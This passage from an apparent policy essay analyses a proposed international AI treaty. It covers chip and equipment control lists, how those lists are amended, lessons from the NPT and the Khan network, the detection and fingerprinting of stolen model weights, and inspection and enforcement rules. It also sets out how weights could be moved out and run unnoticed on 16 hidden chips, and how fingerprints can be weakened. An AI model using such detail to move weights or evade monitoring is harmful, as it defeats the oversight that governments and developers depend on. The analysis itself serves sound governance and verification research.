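| Clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than a set amount of high-bandwidth memory | Total capacity |
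| Chipmaking machines | Lithography, etching, deposition and packaging machines that meet numerical limits | Performance |
| Machine parts | Parts "especially designed or prepared" for listed machines | Purpose |
| Watch list | Fast consumer chips and networking equipment | None; sellers report bulk orders |

The entries should be examples of a general definition, as in INFCIRC/209, so that a new kind of AI processor is not exempt merely because it is unlisted. But companies facing criminal penalties need to know exactly what is covered, so a government should prosecute only for items on the list or items that the technical body has told the seller are covered.

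### Who could change the schedule

National governments can revise their lists with immediate effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with no prior public comment period. Announcing it, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule made sales to China easier, so quick revisions do not necessarily make controls stricter.

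Treaty lists are slower to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties change its lists of chemicals without ratifying an amendment. A change passes if the convention's executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, all the parties decide together. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, the parties added the Novichok group of nerve agents to the lists. The listing took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. Nvidia needed less time than that to design chips around two successive American rules.

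The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires less consent from states so that its limits can change faster. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, if they include a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them.

The MIRI draft gives the head of the technical body a thirty-day emergency power over the cluster threshold and restricted research, but not over the definitions of AI chips or manufacturing equipment. A chip designed to fall outside the definition could therefore stay on sale until every member of the Executive Council agreed to cover it.

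A better procedure would make tightening fast and loosening slow:

> The Technical Body may add an item to this Schedule or lower a threshold with immediate effect, but may not reduce any threshold to less than a third of its value within one year. Such a change lapses after 180 days unless two-thirds of the Parties, including China and the United States, approve it. Removing an item or raising a threshold requires the same vote in advance. The cluster threshold shall not fall below one H100-equivalent without an amendment to this Treaty. Each Party shall update its national list to match within 30 days of any change.

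The limit of one-third matches the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume. At that rate, the cluster threshold would reach its floor of one H100-equivalent during the third year. Parties would then have to decide openly whether to monitor smaller machines, and their parliaments could take part.

Governments would have good reasons to hesitate before letting a technical body change the list with immediate effect. If a country's universities had just bought 10-chip servers, a change could subject those servers to inspection the next day, and the owners would need time to move them into declared facilities. The 120 days that the MIRI draft allows initially would also be fair after each change. Companies would also invest less in hardware if the body could suddenly restrict its use.

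By joining, a state would consent in advance to changes in the thresholds, and it would know how far they could move in a year. States would find it harder to accept new kinds of item, since no number limits what the technical body might add. Drafters could limit additions to hardware that performs at least as well in AI training as something already on the list.

A binding vote also does not automatically change national law. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. Congress would therefore have to authorise the government in advance to copy each change into American export rules. Without that authority, the United States could vote for a lower threshold but be unable to apply it to American companies.

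## Detecting and answering a breach

IAEA inspectors check what non-nuclear-weapon states do with nuclear material, but nobody inspects the nuclear-weapon states for compliance with Article I. Squassoni (2006) points out in *NPT Compliance Issues*, a report for the US Congress, that the NPT has no verification for Article I or Article II, no way of resolving disputes about compliance and no procedure to follow after a breach. Nobody counts warheads under the NPT, even though they would be easier to count than copies of a file. An AI treaty that only copies the wording of Article I would therefore have no means of checking compliance either.

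The IAEA's formal role in the treaty concerns Article III, and the agency describes itself as neither the treaty's secretariat nor responsible for the whole text. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains that inspectors must verify under that article that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, so they also look for undeclared material. But their findings are limited to Article III. When Libya handed over documents proving that it had sought nuclear weapons, the IAEA's board found only that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement.

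### The Khan network

The best-known breaches came to light mainly through informants, seized cargo and a government that changed its mind. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Dutch firm had him translate advanced German designs and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. American intelligence officials later twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could keep watching him.

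Khan built up a network of suppliers for Pakistan's own programme and then used it to sell to other countries. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million in a Dubai hotel room for a set of designs, openDemocracy reports. Iran struggled to buy the parts and returned to the network in 1993 for machines and components. North Korea probably received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

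Libya was the network's largest customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, and an order for 10,000 of a better type. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

By 2003 Western intelligence agencies had informants inside the network. On 4 October American and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, made in a Malaysian factory, from a German ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto. The seizure gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show without exposing all their sources, and Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found equipment to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times'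 *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

Inspectors were more useful afterwards. Libya told them it had turned to Khan in 1995, but members of the network gave a different account. Libya then admitted contacts going back to 1984, as the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* recounts.

The case also exposed a legal gap. Libya and Iran had joined the NPT, but Pakistan had not, so Pakistan broke no promise under the treaty even if its government approved the sales. Pakistani accounts present Khan as a rogue operator. His suppliers included private companies, and the IAEA lists 13 countries where the network had goods made or through which its goods passed.

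In 1986 engineers at one company designed nuclear plants for Libya through a different intermediary, without knowing who the client was. The designs included a plant to recover plutonium. The engineers knew that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate. A ban on knowing assistance might excuse them, but a "should have known" standard probably would not.

### Resolution 1540

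In April 2004, the UN Security Council responded to the danger of private proliferation with *Resolution 1540*, which forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts, including helping or financing them, and control the weapons and related materials, equipment and technology on their territory. Chatham House explains that the Council could make binding rules because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The resolution therefore binds Pakistan, India and Israel too.

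Resolution 1540 has two weaknesses that an AI version would share. It requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and it created a committee to read states' reports rather than a body of inspectors. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so Khan would have qualified only if Pakistan had not authorised him.

A similar resolution on AI could bind states that refused to join a treaty. But Britain, France and Russia could each veto it, even if the United States and China agreed.

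### What a forbidden copy leaves behind

Suppose a company secretly sends a model to a laboratory in a non-party. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. The first evidence of the transfer would be in the company's network records. A hosted service that produced 43 billion tokens a day would send out only about 170 gigabytes of text, at four bytes a token, so a terabyte leaving within an hour should stand out. Access logs may also show who opened the files or used the decryption keys.

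These records are better evidence against a thief than against the company. A company whose model was stolen wants to find out how, but one that sold its model has a reason to alter the logs. Inspectors could require a sealed recorder that the company cannot edit, but the recorder would not detect an employee carrying a drive out of the building.

The recipient needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave room for the working data. The MIRI draft allows that many chips, 16, outside monitored facilities. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home. Satellites that can find a large data centre would not find an installation this small.

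If investigators can examine a suspect model, they can try to link it to its source through fingerprinting. Some methods compare the two models' weights or internal activity, while others compare only their answers to chosen questions. Researchers turn the comparison into a similarity score and call the suspect a derivative if it scores above a chosen threshold. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they can set this threshold by measuring how unrelated models score.

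Some methods of tracing a model to its source have performed very well in tests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the internal patterns behind a model's refusals, traced all 76 derivatives to the correct source family out of six. But the test always assigned a model to one of the six families, so it did not measure how often the method would wrongly match a model from outside them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) did test for false matches, using five base models and about 700 variants, and found almost none.

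Other results would worry a government that had to act on them. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested 36 derivatives of one model and 33 unrelated models. At the threshold its developers highlighted, the method flagged every derivative, but only 82 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. That implies it wrongly flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models (24 per cent).

When real copies are rare, a larger share of accusations will be false. Suppose inspectors tested 1,000 models, of which 10 were forbidden copies. With *AttnDiff*'s error rates at that threshold, they would flag all 10 copies and about 240 other models. Even if the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, only about half of the flagged models would be copies.

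An innocent model is hardest to clear when a different developer built it in a similar way to the original. *Stemma* (2026) includes such models in its tests, but it measures how well its scores rank suspects, and a government could not tell from that how likely a particular accusation is to be wrong. The largest models it tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

Developers can also mark their models' outputs so that a student model trained on them carries a statistical trace. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) ran 100 trials with students trained on marked outputs and 100 with students that were not, and the false positive rate stayed within the limit it had calculated. Such a trace could provide evidence of distillation, whether or not a treaty treats distillation as a transfer.

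A fingerprint match shows where a model came from, but not who passed it on or whether they meant to. Deliberate changes can weaken some fingerprints, and outsiders cannot test a copy that a military laboratory keeps to itself. A match is therefore better used as a reason to ask for an inspection than as proof of a breach.

### Sale, carelessness and theft

The same copy in the same foreign laboratory can result from very different conduct.

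| How the copy left | What the state did wrong | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company or government sent it deliberately | Broke the ban on transfer, if the state ordered it or knowingly let it happen | Payments, messages, informants |
| Poor security let someone take it | Broke a duty to guard the weights, if there was one | Missing protections, ignored warnings, late reports |
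| A thief defeated good security | Nothing, if it investigates and reports the theft | Earlier security tests, complete logs |

Khan's career shows how easily these cases overlap. The Dutch firm was careless with its designs, the authorities then suspected Khan but left him free on American advice, and he later sold what he had learned.

International law covers the middle case with the concept of due diligence, which requires a state to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the court required states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, and added that this depends partly on their capacity to influence the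 people responsible. A government has great influence over an AI company in its territory, because it can set security rules, test compliance and shut the company down.

Resolution 1540 gives some idea of what such rules would cover, since it requires states to "account for and secure" weapons-related items in production, use, storage and transport. For weights, a treaty could use more specific standards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. They recommend measures such as keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. At the highest level, physical limits on bandwidth make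 it slow to move a large file out.

Nevo and colleagues expected the fifth level to take years of further work. Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, but did not claim that its protections would stop the most capable states. A treaty that held governments liable for every theft would therefore hold them to a standard no company could meet. It would also encourage them to hide thefts. A duty based on effort could read:

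> Each Party shall ensure that every holder of a covered model in its jurisdiction meets the security level that Annex D assigns to that model, and shall test this at least once a year. A holder that has good reason to suspect that someone has copied the weights without permission shall tell its government within 24 hours, and the government shall tell the Technical Body within 72 hours. A Party that has met these duties is not responsible for the theft.

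The weakness of this clause is that the models most worth stealing may need better security than currently exists. If so, a careful government would have to decide whether to let a company keep such a model at all.

### How the MIRI draft looks for violations

Articles IX to XII of the MIRI draft supply much of what the NPT leaves out. To verify the ban on research, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Interviewing each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies once a year would mean about 20 interviews every working day, which is feasible. But a researcher's home state may oversee the interview, and people will say less about a secret project with their own government in the room. The draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also provides for monitoring researchers'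 whereabouts, which the MIRI draft drops.

Article X protects people who report violations. It offers them and their families asylum and safe travel, voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and forbids retaliation. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the NPT protects an informant from their own government. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but worry that governments would see this as paying their citizens to defect.

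However, these protections cover reports of violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Because the draft has no general ban on transferring weights, an employee who saw a company send a model to a non-party would have to argue that the transfer posed such a risk. A ban on transfers would remove the need for that argument.

Parties may also use satellites and other intelligence methods, and must not hide violations from these methods. If credible evidence emerges, parties can request a challenge inspection, and the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. This deadline works for a hidden data centre, which nobody can dismantle unnoticed in a day, but does little to catch a copied file, which someone can move or delete in minutes.

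Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft requires the consensus of its Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. No state had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by 2025, even though its rule makes inspections harder to block.

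Intrusive monitoring can also reveal military and commercial secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a "security-transparency tradeoff" and proposes AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. Such an agent in charge of a data centre might refuse to send model weights to a non-party, but a person with access could still copy them.

### Disputes and the use of force

Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is still long enough for about 2,300 H100s to perform 10^24 FLOP, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

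Article XII describes these actions, which range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes. A state may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Outside emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not seize territory. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but the article does not require its approval beforehand.

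This arrangement could escalate a dispute instead of settling it. Since Council decisions need consensus, the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. The other country would then have to accept the suspected violation or act alone against a nuclear-armed rival, which would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. Intelligence can also be wrong. The same kind of sources that exposed Khan's network helped lead to the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist.

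The legal basis is also doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments deny that this covers a distant threat. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and a non-party would not have consented to Article XII.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a threat to their survival regardless of a treaty's terms, and that stating the consequences openly deters violations and limits abuse. They cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But force, though it may destroy equipment, can also leave other states knowing less about what remains. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the IAEA has not been able to carry out safeguards at the attacked facilities since. The agency stopped almost all safeguards work in the country after new American and Israeli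 attacks began on 28 February 2026. After the 1998 bombing of Iraq, another precedent Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors did not return for almost four years.

Peaceful pressure can fail too. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, after the country announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons.

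### Why a copy is hard to take back

After Libya gave up its programme, Britain and the United States dismantled and removed what remained of it, but they could not do the same with everything the network had sold. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and therefore easy to pass on. In 2007 Switzerland destroyed files belonging to three Swiss members of the network. About a year later, officials found copies of some of them in the federal prosecutors' own archive.

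Libya obtained a weapon design but still lacked the fissile material and skills to build a bomb, and much of its equipment was barely unpacked. By contrast, someone who receives a model's weights needs only chips and competent engineers to use them, and punishing the sender does not take away the recipient's copy.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that without large numbers of AI chips, a non-party could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. This is a good reply for commercial use, because a government that wanted to offer the model to millions of people would need thousands of chips, which intelligence agencies would be more likely to find.

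The reply is weaker for a small group that does not care about cost. The earlier estimate for hosted models was 43 billion tokens a day from 1,000 H100s. At that rate, the 16 hidden chips can produce about 690 million tokens a day, which would be plenty for a few dozen people working on a weapon or a cyberattack.

A halt in AI progress would also make a stolen copy valuable for longer. Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones within months, so a thief gains only a short lead. If a treaty stopped developers from training better models, the stolen one could remain among the best for years, and its developer would have to keep the remaining copies secure for as long as the halt lasted.
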